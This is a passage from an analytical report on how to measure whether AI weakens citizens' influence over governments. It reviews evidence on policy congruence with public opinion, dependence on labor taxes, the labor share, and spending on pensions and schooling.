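But these figures leave out the public's influence on which bills are brought forward. Party leaders have reason to choose bills that voters like, which is probably why the average bill in the study had 60 percent support. *Collective Representation in Congress* also leaves out the many issues on which existing law is popular and no one proposes a change, such as nutrition labels on food. The researchers suspect that counting these issues would raise congruence.

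Public support was more strongly linked to passage in the House than in the Senate. Of the 95 bills that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 87 percent of the popular ones and 50 percent of the unpopular ones, while the Senate passed 54 percent and 35 percent. The researchers concluded that a bill's chances in the Senate did not depend on public support, although on these raw counts popular bills did somewhat better there too. The Senate never voted on 22 bills that had passed the House, 19 of which the public had supported.

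Senate rules explain much of this. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party. Bills that divided Republican and Democratic voters tended to fail in the Senate unless the majority had 60 seats or could use a special budget procedure. Even bills that both parties' voters liked often failed when different parties controlled the two chambers. In 2019 and 2020, for example, the House passed bills on background checks for gun buyers and on drug prices that were popular with voters in both parties, but the Senate passed neither.

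To look for change over time, the researchers combined their results with Gilens's data into a series covering 1981 to 2022. Congruence ranged between roughly 40 and 60 percent and was, if anything, higher in the 2000s than in the 1980s. It peaked around 2009 and 2010, when Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats. The series shows no long decline before modern AI arrived, but also shows that a few Senate seats can change congruence considerably while citizens' economic importance to the government stays the same.

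### Earlier declines

Older studies did find declines. Alan Monroe compared poll majorities with national policy and found that they matched on 63 percent of issues from 1960 to 1979 but only 55 percent from 1980 to 1993. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro found that changes in social policy went in the same direction as changes in opinion 67 percent of the time in the mid-1980s but only 37 percent of the time in the early 1990s.

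Monroe's figures and the 55 percent from the 2025 study measure different things, so together they don't establish that congruence fell in the 1980s and then held steady. Monroe used whatever policy questions pollsters had asked, while the 2025 study used major bills before Congress. Gilens allowed four years for a proposal to become policy, while the 2025 study covered each bill only within a two-year term. Jacobs and Shapiro did not measure whether policy matched majority opinion. A government could move policy toward public opinion and still leave it far from what most people wanted.

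Even with one method, a different mix of poll questions can change the measured congruence when the government's behavior has not changed. Suppose a government adopts 20 percent of all proposals regardless of public opinion. If the public supported 70 percent of the proposals in a set of polls, congruence would be 38 percent. If the public supported only 40 percent of them, congruence would be 56 percent, because the government's inaction would match public opinion more often.

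Monroe's measure fell by 8 points and Jacobs and Shapiro's by 30 decades before AI could have been responsible, whether because politics changed or because the choice of questions did. A similar drop in the late 2020s would therefore not be unusual enough by itself to suggest that AI caused it.

### Expert ratings and feeling heard

Matching polls to policies is slow, and expert ratings are only a partial substitute. The Varieties of Democracy project, based in Sweden, asks experts every year to rate nearly all countries on such things as the freedom of their elections and how widely leaders consult before changing policy. These ratings cover many autocracies where nobody has matched polls to policy, but most of them describe institutions and procedures, as does the World Bank index that Prichard and colleagues used in their study of taxation. An expert can judge whether an opposition newspaper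 is free to publish much more easily than whether 200 policy decisions followed public opinion.

Experts' scores could also change because they had read about a widely discussed theory of disempowerment, before any government had changed. The ratings would probably detect an open attack on elections, but they would be a poor way to detect a parliament gradually paying less attention to voters.

Since the 1950s, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has tracked whether citizens feel heard by measuring how many agree that public officials don't care much what people like them think. About a quarter agreed in 1960, and around six in ten did by the mid-1990s. The congruence series that begins in 1981 shows no comparable decline over the second half of that period.

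People's answers also depend on whether their party won the last election and on what they hear about politics. Enns suggests that headlines about Gilens and Page's work may have convinced some Americans that they had less influence than they really did. This makes people's answers an unreliable measure of how closely policy follows public preferences. Feeling ignored still matters, because people who think voting is useless may stop voting, and politicians would then have less reason to listen to them.

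### How firm the baseline is

The firmest baseline is congruence in the United States, which ranged from 40 to 60 percent between 1981 and 2022. A drop from 55 to 45 percent over the next few years would still be within the normal variation of the past four decades.

The best estimate of responsiveness is Enns's, for the American public as a whole. It is clearly above zero, but it covers only 1981 to 2002 and treats those years as a single period, so it does not show how much responsiveness normally varies over time. There is no reliable baseline for separate income groups, and none at all for the very rich. The data for the four European countries end between 2012 and 2016.

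Nearly all of this evidence therefore predates the widespread use of generative AI, which began in late 2022. It can serve as a baseline, but any later measurement would have to use the same rules for choosing issues and judging outcomes. This is feasible for the United States, because the survey behind the study of Congress still runs every year, and Gilens described and shared his data thoroughly enough for Enns to reproduce his numbers almost exactly. In most other countries, researchers would have to build a baseline after AI had already begun to spread.

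## How much do governments depend on taxing work?

Data on taxes have fewer gaps than data on how policy follows public opinion, and most rich countries have published comparable tax figures for decades. The US federal government gets between two-thirds and 84 percent of its revenue from taxes on work, depending on how one classifies income tax. The average rich country gets about half of its tax revenue from them. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, the share of revenue that comes from taxes on work will probably fall, but changes in tax laws and energy prices have caused equally large shifts in the past.

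### What counts as a tax on work

Payroll taxes are clearly taxes on work. Individual income tax is harder to classify, because people also pay it on dividends, rent, pensions and gains from selling shares.

The research organization RAND published two different figures, within three months, for how much the United States depends on taxing work. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, count all individual income tax and payroll tax, which made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts taxes on labor at about two-thirds. A paper from the think tank Brookings gives about three-quarters, citing a congressional report. According to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank*, the Brookings paper also puts individual income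 tax at about 49 percent of federal tax revenue and payroll taxes at about 36 percent. Those shares add up to 85 percent, so the two lower figures make sense only if they leave out some income tax. The two-thirds figure implies that about three-fifths of individual income tax falls on pay, and the three-quarters figure implies about four-fifths.

An AI boom could push the broad and narrow counts in opposite directions. If investors sell AI shares at a profit, they pay individual income tax on the gain, and the broad count treats that as a tax on work. The sums could be large. Fortune (2026) describes research finding that capital gains taxes did more than anything else to raise federal revenue in the 1990s. The narrow count avoids this mistake, but it requires detailed data from tax returns, which the US tax authority publishes with a delay of about two years.

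Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* compares the 84 percent for the United States with 42 percent for the United Kingdom. The British figure covers nearly all of the country's taxes, but the American one leaves out state and local governments, which rely heavily on sales and property taxes.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts taxes at every level of government in the same way. In its figures for the early 2020s, individual income tax and social security contributions supplied about half of tax revenue in the average member country. They supplied about two-thirds in the United States, 65 percent in Germany, a little over half in Denmark and less than a fifth in Chile, which relies mainly on consumption and corporate taxes. The American figure matches Wenger's number only by coincidence, since the OECD includes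 state and local taxes and all individual income tax.

Consumption taxes, such as sales tax and value-added tax, don't fit neatly into any of these counts, because a shopper pays the same tax whether the money came from a wage, a dividend or a government benefit. While most people live on their pay, leaving these taxes out understates how much a government depends on work. But if people lost that pay and spent other income instead, counting all consumption taxes as taxes on work would hide the loss.

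One way to count consumption taxes is to divide them by where households get the money they spend. Suppose that, out of every 100 in revenue, a hypothetical government collects 45 from taxes on work, 30 from consumption taxes and 25 from other sources. If wages pay for 70 percent of household spending, 21 of the 30 also comes from work, for a total of 66 from work. If AI takes jobs and benefits replace the lost pay, so that wages cover only half of spending, the total falls to 60, even before counting any drop in the 45 from taxes on work.

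Researchers would do best to report both figures, because governments may rely more on consumption taxes as AI spreads. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect this shift. A switch from income tax to value-added tax would lower the narrow measure even if the same people still funded the government.

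### What moves the percentage

Labor-tax dependence can be written as

$$D = \frac{\tau_L s_L}{\tau_L s_L + \tau_K (1 - s_L) + N}.$$

As before, $s_L$ is the labor share, and $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ are the tax rates on income from labor and capital. The new term, $N$, is all other revenue as a fraction of national income. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries tax labor income significantly more than capital income. In those countries, total revenue therefore also shrinks relative to the economy when the labor share falls.

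The table shows tax revenue per 100 units of national income in a hypothetical country that taxes labor at 25 percent and capital at 15 percent. These rates are close to the ones Dynan and colleagues use for extra income going to the richest fifth of Americans.

| Case | Total revenue | Revenue from work | Labor-tax dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share is 60 percent | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Labor share falls to 50 percent | 20 | 12.5 | 62.5% |
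| Labor share falls to 50 percent and capital tax rises to 17 percent | 21 | 12.5 | 60% |
| Labor share stays at 60 percent and a windfall adds 4 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Labor share stays at 60 percent and a reform taxes labor at 20 percent and capital at 22.5 percent | 21 | 12 | 57% |

At these rates, labor-tax dependence falls by nearly 0.9 points for each point the labor share falls. If the government replaces the lost revenue by taxing capital more, dependence falls a little further.

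The windfall and the tax reform both lower labor-tax dependence more than the ten-point fall in the labor share does, even though workers keep their full share of income in both cases. Someone who saw only the last column would worry about the wrong country. Revenue from work helps to identify the windfall because it stays at 15 percent of national income, and checking tax rates identifies the reform. A useful warning system would therefore report the labor share and tax rates alongside labor-tax dependence.

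### The labor share now

American employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Their share is shrinking because profits have grown much faster than pay, not because pay is falling.

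Another official series, which covers businesses outside farming, was higher, at 52.8 percent in the second quarter, also a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This series includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, while the 49.6 percent covers only employees' pay, as a share of the whole economy's income. A third series, which also allows for self-employment, put the labor share at 57 percent in 2023. Much of the gap of more than seven points between that number and the 49.6 percent comes from the different definitions rather than from a decline over the three years.

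The decline in the labor share began long before generative AI. Among nonfarm businesses, the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the fall began in 2001, after decades at 60 to 65 percent (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The newest readings are slightly below the recent range, and whether AI contributed to that is a separate question.

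The federal government came to rely more on taxing workers over these decades, even though the labor share fell by roughly ten points. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 60 percent of federal revenue in 1960 and 84 percent in 2024, according to the government's historical budget tables. Tax decisions outweighed the fall in the labor share. Congress raised the combined payroll tax on most wages from 6 percent to about 15 percent, partly to pay for Medicare, and corporate tax shrank from 23 percent of revenue to about 11 percent.

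### How far AI might lower it

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled the American economy up to 2030 for an institute run by the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. In a survey of American adults, the median respondent expected something closer to the middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4 percent.

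At the illustrative tax rates of 25 and 15 percent, the extreme scenario would cut labor-tax dependence from 71 to 58 percent in about four years. But revenue from taxes on work would hardly fall. The economy in that scenario is 32 percent larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If national income was originally 100, taxes on work would still raise just under 15, about as much as before, while taxes on capital would rise from 6 to about 11. Like oil states, the government would have a new source of revenue in addition to the old one.

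In the most drastic of four scenarios from Dynan and colleagues, labor's share of income falls to a similar level, but much more slowly. Productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than official projections assume, GDP after thirty years is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. If labor started with 60 percent of national income, it would end up with about 44 percent. Voters would have several elections in which to respond, compared with perhaps only one or two in the faster model.

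### What the new income is worth to a government

How much revenue a government gets from AI depends heavily on which kind of capital income AI produces. To estimate an average tax rate, Dynan and colleagues start with figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, for new investments that only just cover the cost of funding them. These will be taxed at an effective rate of about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings, or roughly 10 percent on average. Profits above that level, and returns on existing assets, face corporate tax at 21 percent and then capital gains tax at an effective rate of about 9 percent, for a combined rate of 28 percent. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of AI's returns fall into each group, which gives an average of 19 percent, and they lower this to 15 percent to allow for evasion.

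Dynan and colleagues estimate that a dollar of AI income that goes only to capital brings in 42 percent less tax than it would at 25.9 percent, which is CBO's figure for the average federal tax rate on the richest fifth of households. In their most drastic scenario, federal debt after thirty years is lower by 49 percent of GDP than it would have been without the extra growth. If the same people received the extra income as a mix of pay and capital income, the debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

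Rising inequality can instead increase revenue. In another scenario from Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the gains go only to workers and capital owners in the richest fifth. Because high earners pay higher rates, debt falls by 49 percent of GDP, compared with 39 percent if everyone gains in proportion. A government could therefore depend more on taxing work but collect the tax from fewer workers, and most citizens would lose whatever bargaining power comes from paying it.

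The Budget Lab at Yale University found a similar penalty over a shorter period. In its scenario of rapid AI growth, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and the labor share falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than CBO's forecast, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. In the scenario of slower AI growth, revenue hardly changes. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the $216 billion gain.

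Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036. Five side effects of AI, including a shift of income from labor to capital, longer lives and higher interest rates, could cancel more than half of that improvement. None of these studies shows the government soon becoming rich enough to stop caring about its taxpayers.

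RAND's researchers are more worried that revenue will fall outright. Price and Suresh describe four scenarios, which depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or have to sell at roughly what their systems cost to run. They consider both a complete replacement of human labor and a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

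If workers don't find new jobs and AI companies have a monopoly, most of the workers' lost pay becomes profit. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap instead, it undercuts many existing firms, prices fall, and profits shrink along with wages. Tax receipts could then drop even if the economy produced as much as before. If displaced workers find similar jobs, the long-run tax base stays largely intact, but the disruption would still hurt the budget as a recession does.

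Only the monopoly scenarios would give the government a large new source of money that did not come from ordinary residents. If AI is cheap, tax revenue from labor and capital could fall together, so the government's dependence on labor taxes might hardly change even if both the state and its citizens suffered a serious loss of income.

Dynan and colleagues are more optimistic than Price and Suresh partly because they make a different assumption about who loses work. They ignore any revenue lost when income moves from displaced workers to capital, because those workers may be badly paid and so pay little income tax. Wenger expects AI to displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next fifteen years, and to most affect highly paid people such as lawyers, software developers and financial professionals. If Wenger is right, the ignored revenue loss could be large. Korinek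 and colleagues also expect most of the damage in white-collar work, which supports RAND's assumption.

### The case that the tax base will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, considers these fears overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that workers displaced by earlier technologies moved into new occupations. In Long's data, the labor share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, as computers and the internet arrived.

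She also calculates how far the labor share would have to fall to reduce tax revenue. Her model starts with a labor share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion. Economic growth alone would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. The labor share would have to drop to roughly 52 percent within that year to cancel the increase, and keep falling to about 21 percent to hold revenue below its starting level for a decade.

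Long's model leaves out two taxes whose effects roughly cancel out. It applies a 17 percent tax to labor, which appears to cover income tax but not the payroll taxes that take about another 15 percent of most pay, so it understates the revenue the government loses when a worker loses a job. But it also overstates the loss by assuming that income lost by workers yields no tax at all, when the new recipients would pay perhaps 15 percent. If income moves from a tax rate of 32 percent to one of 15 percent, the government loses 17 percent of it, the same rate Long used.

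A bigger weakness is that revenue in the model grows by about 4 percent a year, which must include inflation. A government whose revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years could buy much less with it by the end. Budgets would therefore come under strain well before the labor share fell as far as Long calculates. Still, her calculation is a fair argument against expecting AI to bankrupt the government within a few years.

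In Long's ten-year example, the labor share falls by almost two-thirds while the government collects nearly as many dollars as before. Stable revenue is a poor answer to the disempowerment argument, which concerns where the money comes from. Her case against disempowerment therefore rests on the history of the labor share. That history is reassuring about technologies that replaced particular tasks, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could also do many of the new jobs.

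### False alarms

The jump in Norway's petroleum forecast for 2026 was small compared with the surge that began in 2021. European gas prices rose sharply that year, and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Norway taxes oil and gas companies' profits at 78 percent and also earns income from its own stakes, so its government's net cash flow from petroleum rose from just over 100 billion kroner in 2020 to almost 1,300 billion in 2022. It was still close to 1,000 billion in 2023.

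The OECD records the tax part of this money as corporate income tax. In its data, Norwegian corporate tax rose from less than 3 percent of GDP in 2020 to more than 15 percent in 2022. Income tax and social security contributions fell from more than half of tax revenue to roughly two-fifths. That change is at least as large as the one the extreme AI scenario would produce at the illustrative tax rates, and it took two years instead of four.

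Norwegians still worked and paid tax, and in September 2021 they voted out their government in an ordinary election. Gas prices later fell, and the percentage began to recover. Comparing taxes on residents with the size of the mainland economy would have avoided most of the false alarm, because that comparison excludes petroleum taxes and the inflated value of the gas. Waiting a few years would also have helped, since decoupling means a lasting change. But a researcher who waited for the price of AI services or AI shares to settle would lose some of the early warning that makes tax data attractive.

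Tariffs have a smaller effect. US customs duties rose from about $77 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to about $195 billion in 2025. With all other revenue held constant, an increase of that size lowers the broad count of labor-tax dependence from 84 to 82 percent. At the illustrative rates, a fall of about two points in the labor share would lower it by the same amount. But tariffs hardly reduce a government's dependence on its residents, who pay much of the tariffs through higher prices.

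A tax reform designed to protect the budget from AI could cause a larger false alarm. Price and Suresh recommend relying less on labor income and more on corporate and excise taxes. If Congress took their advice before AI had displaced many people, labor-tax dependence would drop while workers were as important to the economy as ever. The drop would still matter somewhat, because the new taxes would make it easier for the government to manage without workers later.

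Labor-tax dependence is therefore more useful for deciding which governments to examine than for showing that citizens have lost influence. The labor share, published quarterly, can give a first indication, and tax receipts can show whether the government has begun to profit from the change. A fall in both that lasted several years, without a tax reform or a jump in commodity prices, would be a good reason to examine how that government treats its citizens. Even then, the fall would only establish a possible cause of disempowerment.

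## What would public spending on citizens reveal?

A government that needed its citizens' work less would have less reason to educate them, but it might still spend more on them in total. Benefit payments rise when people lose their jobs, and pension spending rises as people live longer. Some autocracies with oil money spend heavily on people who have almost no say in politics. Spending on children's schooling is a better guide than total welfare spending, though it can mislead too.

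### Schools, pensions and favors

The disempowerment argument leads to a clear prediction about only one part of the welfare budget, the spending that makes people more productive and so earns back some of its cost in taxes. This spending includes schools, universities, job training and health care for people of working age.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will replace it. A government that cared only about future tax receipts would do the same. A child who started school in 2026 will probably start work in the 2040s, so such a government should already doubt whether primary schools are worth funding. Education spending could therefore fall before the labor share does, though few governments plan budgets that far ahead.

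The law usually sets who qualifies for pensions, unemployment benefits and disability benefits, and how much they get, so spending on unemployment benefits would rise automatically if AI put people out of work. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of national income on education, 8 percent on pensions and 1 percent on unemployment benefits. If education fell to 4 percent while pensions rose to 9 percent and unemployment benefits to 4 percent, the total would still rise from 14 to 17 percent.

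Rulers can also hand out favors, such as land, government jobs or one-time cash payments. A favor can be worth as much as a pension, but a ruler can withhold it from critics, so recipients are less free to complain. Alaska's dividend falls between a favor and a pension, because every eligible resident gets it but politicians decide the amount each year.

Official statistics don't sort spending this way. A job a ruler gives to a loyal family may appear in the accounts as a teacher's salary, and health budgets rarely separate a worker's operation from a retiree's. The main international database, the OECD's *Public and private social expenditure* (2025), leaves out education, so the usual figure for social spending excludes the item about which the theory makes its clearest prediction.

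### Current spending

Public social spending in OECD countries averaged just over 20 percent of GDP in 2018, according to Austaxpolicy's *Social Expenditure Update 2019* (2019). It rose to about 23 percent in 2020 because of the pandemic. About a fifth of that increase came from the fall in GDP rather than from extra spending (Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*). By 2024 the average had fallen to about 21 percent. Austria spent 31.6 percent, France 30.6, Germany 27.9 and Japan 24.7, while the United States was slightly below the average.

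The European Union uses a different definition, under which its members spent €4.9 trillion on social benefits in 2024, according to EUbusiness' *Finland, France and Austria spend most on social benefits in the EU* (2025). That was 27.3 percent of GDP, up 0.6 percentage points from 2023, and spending rose in every member country.

Public spending on education, by contrast, has been flat or slightly falling as a share of GDP since the mid-2000s, according to the OECD chapter *Education*. It averaged 4.9 percent of GDP across OECD countries in 2023. Education's share of government spending fell from 10.9 percent in 2015 to 10.1 percent in 2022, according to the OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance*. In the European Union, that share is 9.7 percent and has begun to stabilize, according to *Investing in Education 2026*.

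Total public and private spending per student in schools and universities rose by 11.9 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2022, even as other items took a larger part of the budget. Someone who looked only at these shares might miss that increase and think the predicted shift from investment to benefits had begun before modern AI arrived.

Comparisons between countries also depend on the measure. The table shows public and private spending per student in 2022, from primary school through university, adjusted for price differences.

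| Country | Spending per student | As a percentage of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | $8,068 | 26% |
| Slovak Republic | $11,259 | 28% |
| Portugal | $12,956 | 29% |
| OECD average | $15,023 | 25% |

All three countries spend less than the average in dollars and more than the average relative to their income.

Many governments are now looking for savings in education. In the OECD's survey for 2025 and 2026, about three-fifths of the 39 respondents reported cost-saving measures, most often in higher education, though about a quarter planned to spend more. Sweden ended a grant that helped unemployed adults with little schooling return to study. The government's reason was that much of the money had gone to people outside the intended group, though the cut looks like what the theory predicts for people with poor job prospects. Thailand is merging schools with fewer than 120 students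 because birth rates have fallen.

Spending on job training is a poor early sign of disempowerment for another reason. When AI first displaces workers, an elected government will probably spend more on retraining them, because they will demand it. A cut might come only years later, after retraining has failed to get the workers jobs.

### Generous autocracies

Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget allocated about 200 billion of its 1,285 billion riyals, or 16 percent, to education. That share is well above the OECD average, although Saudi citizens do not elect a national legislature. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 under a single autocrat. A researcher who judged citizens' political influence by their public services would rate it high in both countries.

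Eibl and Hertog explained Oman's generosity by fear of revolt, and the same explanation fits Saudi Arabia. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced packages worth about $130 billion, including bonuses for public employees, half a million homes and 60,000 security jobs. Few Saudis had protested, so their influence came from the possibility that they would revolt.

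Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, proposed a general explanation of how nontax revenue helps both dictatorships and democracies survive. In his model, the rich minority that controls a dictatorship spends this revenue on the poor to prevent a revolt. The majority that controls a democracy uses it to lower taxes on the rich, who might otherwise back a coup.

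Morrison tested the model with data from 1973 to 2001. He defined non-tax revenue as government spending minus tax revenue, so it included income from state oil companies, foreign aid and borrowing. In Bahrain, it covered an average of 77 percent of spending. His estimates for 55 countries under dictatorship imply that a lasting increase of one dollar per resident in non-tax revenue was eventually associated with about 38 cents more spending per resident on health, education, housing and welfare. In 66 democracies, it was associated with about 28 cents less in income tax.

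Both results follow partly from how the regressions were set up. The regression for dictatorships held tax revenue constant, so more non-tax revenue meant more total spending, and it would be surprising if none of the increase went to social programs. The regression for democracies held total spending constant, so more non-tax revenue meant less tax of some kind. Income tax is also a rough measure of what the rich pay, because most workers in wealthy countries pay it too.

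Morrison's figures show that dictatorships didn't keep all the extra money for the army and the ruling family. They spent about 38 cents of each extra dollar of non-tax revenue on social programs, compared with 48 cents of each extra dollar of tax revenue. A dictatorship that replaced taxes with a windfall might therefore spend slightly less on its people, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. When Morrison split non-tax revenue into three parts, the part that included state oil companies had no statistically significant lasting effect on social spending, though the sample was smaller.

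The Gulf states are better evidence than these regressions that generous spending doesn't prove citizens have political influence. Morrison's results for democracies suggest that a government with AI revenue might use part of it to cut taxes instead of improving services.

### Pensioners

Pensioners are the strongest evidence against the idea that governments look after people only because they need those people's work. Most pensioners do little or no paid work, and nobody expects them to fight in a war. Yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in the OECD, at about 8 percent of GDP in the 2019 update. Spending on them had grown by about 1 percent a year over the previous decade. In the European Union, old-age benefits made up 41.5 percent of all social benefits in 2024, according to EUbusiness. This is about 11 percent of GDP, more than twice what OECD governments typically spend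 on education.

The simplest explanation is that older people vote, and in large numbers, as people who lost their jobs to AI could too.

Pensioners' earlier work and contributions often give them a weaker claim to their benefits than people assume. In 1960, the US Supreme Court ruled that paying Social Security taxes does not give a worker a contractual right to a pension, and that Congress can change the benefits. Retirees therefore depend on politics to keep their pensions.

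Workers supply much of that political support. Many would have to help their parents if pensions shrank, and nearly all hope to retire themselves. Workers also fund most of the pensions. Many governments raised social security contribution rates in 2024 because of aging populations and health costs, according to the OECD's *Governments increased tax revenues in 2024 to meet rising spending needs* (2025). If AI removed most wages, pensioners would lose their main source of funding and many of their allies.

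France offers a small test of whether workers' economic power or their votes matter more. In 2023, workers led large strikes against raising the pension age from 62 to 64, and the government raised it anyway. In 2025, a government without a majority in parliament agreed to suspend the increase to stay in office. The strikes probably affected how people voted in between, but it took those elections to get the increase suspended.

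People who have never been able to earn much might be a closer precedent for those whom AI kept out of work all their lives. In the United States, the average retired worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for poor people who are old or disabled, paid at most $994. Most single recipients of it cannot have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit unchanged since 1989. Past contributions apparently make a large difference to how much people receive, though people without them still get something.

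Comparing democracies with dictatorships could show how much votes contribute to public spending on citizens. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) cites a cross-country study by Gil, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin that found no relationship between democracy and any policy outcome. If dictatorships pay pensions as generous as those in similar democracies, votes cannot be the main reason governments pay them.

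Acemoglu and colleagues distrust comparisons of this kind because countries differ in many other ways, so they tracked up to 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 as some became democracies. Tax revenue relative to GDP eventually rose by about 16 percent after democratization, and more children attended secondary school. They found no consistent fall in inequality, and they present these results as correlations, not proof of cause. The results suggest that votes affect what governments do, but they don't show whether votes protect pensioners in particular.

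### Why governments built schools

If governments first built schools because they needed skilled workers, they might lose interest in schooling when AI replaces those workers. If they built schools because voters demanded them, school budgets should be safer as long as elections continue. Research by political scientist Agustina Paglayan suggests that many governments had a different motive.

Paglayan (2021) assembled data on 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*. On average, central governments began regulating primary schools about a century before their country first became a democracy. A decade before that transition, more than two-thirds of school-age children attended primary school. On average, democratization made little or no difference to primary enrollment.

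In about a quarter of the countries that democratized, most people had no access to primary school beforehand, and primary enrollment grew afterward. In the others, secondary enrollment grew instead, which fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that fear of rebellion drove much of the earlier expansion of primary schooling. Using data on 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015, she estimates that a civil war eventually raised primary enrollment by 11.2 percentage points, from a prewar level of about 20 percent. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government concentrated new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Chilean politicians had come to believe that schools would teach poor children to obey. Paglayan found that neither a wish to placate the rebels nor the needs of industry explained where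 the schools were built.

Frederick II of Prussia had similar aims a century earlier. He wanted rural teachers to educate children "far enough that they neither steal nor murder," and worried that those who learned more would leave for the cities. England led the Industrial Revolution but trailed the rest of Europe in primary schooling, which counts against the theory that states educate people because industry needs them. Paglayan accepts that industrial plans mattered in some later cases, such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s.

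Kulveit and colleagues cite her 2022 article to support their claim that states provided schooling because they depended on their citizens. The citation is defensible if dependence includes needing people to obey, but that definition changes the prediction about school budgets. A government that wanted obedient citizens would keep paying for schools after it stopped needing skilled workers, and might cut them only if it found a cheaper way to keep order. Steady spending on schools would then be weak evidence that citizens had any influence.

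### Spending per child

The most informative single figure is probably public spending on schools per child, relative to national income per person. If $E$ is public spending on schools, $n$ the number of school-age children, $Y$ national income and $P$ the population, the measure is

$$\frac{E/n}{Y/P} = \frac{E/Y}{n/P}.$$

The right-hand side is education's share of national income divided by children's share of the population. If a country spends 4 percent of its income on schools and 16 percent of its people are of school age, the result is 25 percent. If those figures fall to 3.5 and 14 percent, the result is still 25 percent, so a drop in spending that matches a falling birth rate doesn't set off a false alarm. Counting all children, instead of only those enrolled, also prevents a government from improving its figure by keeping children out of school.

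Education spending as a share of GDP lacks this correction. Our World in Data's *Public spending on education as a share of GDP* (2026) cautions that a higher share does not necessarily mean more money per student or better results. The Jerusalem Post's *OECD data for 2023 highlights a significant gap in Israel's education system* explains that Israel spends a larger share of GDP on education than the OECD average but less per student, because nearly half its people are under 24.

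The new measure still depends on national income, which can grow for reasons that have little to do with most residents. The Irish Times' *Ireland spends less on education than all OECD countries, new data shows* (2026) evidently refers to spending relative to GDP, because Ireland spent $12,699 per secondary student, only 11 percent below the OECD average of $14,291. The profits of foreign companies inflate Irish GDP, which makes the country's education spending look far less generous than it is. The number of primary teachers had also risen by 27 percent in seven years.

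AI could have the same effect in many countries. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, the American economy is 32 percent larger by 2030. If the population stayed the same and spending per child rose by 10 percent after inflation, a measure that began at 25 percent would fall to 21 percent. Children would have better-funded schools, but the government would be spending a smaller share of the country's income on them.

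Anyone using the measure should therefore also track inflation-adjusted spending per child. A fall in both this figure and the ratio would be more worrying than a fall in the ratio alone. Even then, schools might have become cheaper to run. Teachers' pay makes up most of the cost, so a general fall in wages would reduce school budgets without reducing the number of teachers, and AI tutors might replace some teaching at a lower price. An aging population and public debt could also reduce school budgets, even without AI.

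A government could also maintain its spending while schools got worse. Across the OECD, average spending per student below university level rose by 13.5 percent between 2015 and 2022, yet average scores in the OECD's 2022 tests of 15-year-olds were the lowest on record in reading, mathematics and science. Paglayan calculated a correlation of only 0.26 between countries' education spending and their students' mathematics scores. Test results would help show whether children were still learning, but not whether the government still cared whether they did.

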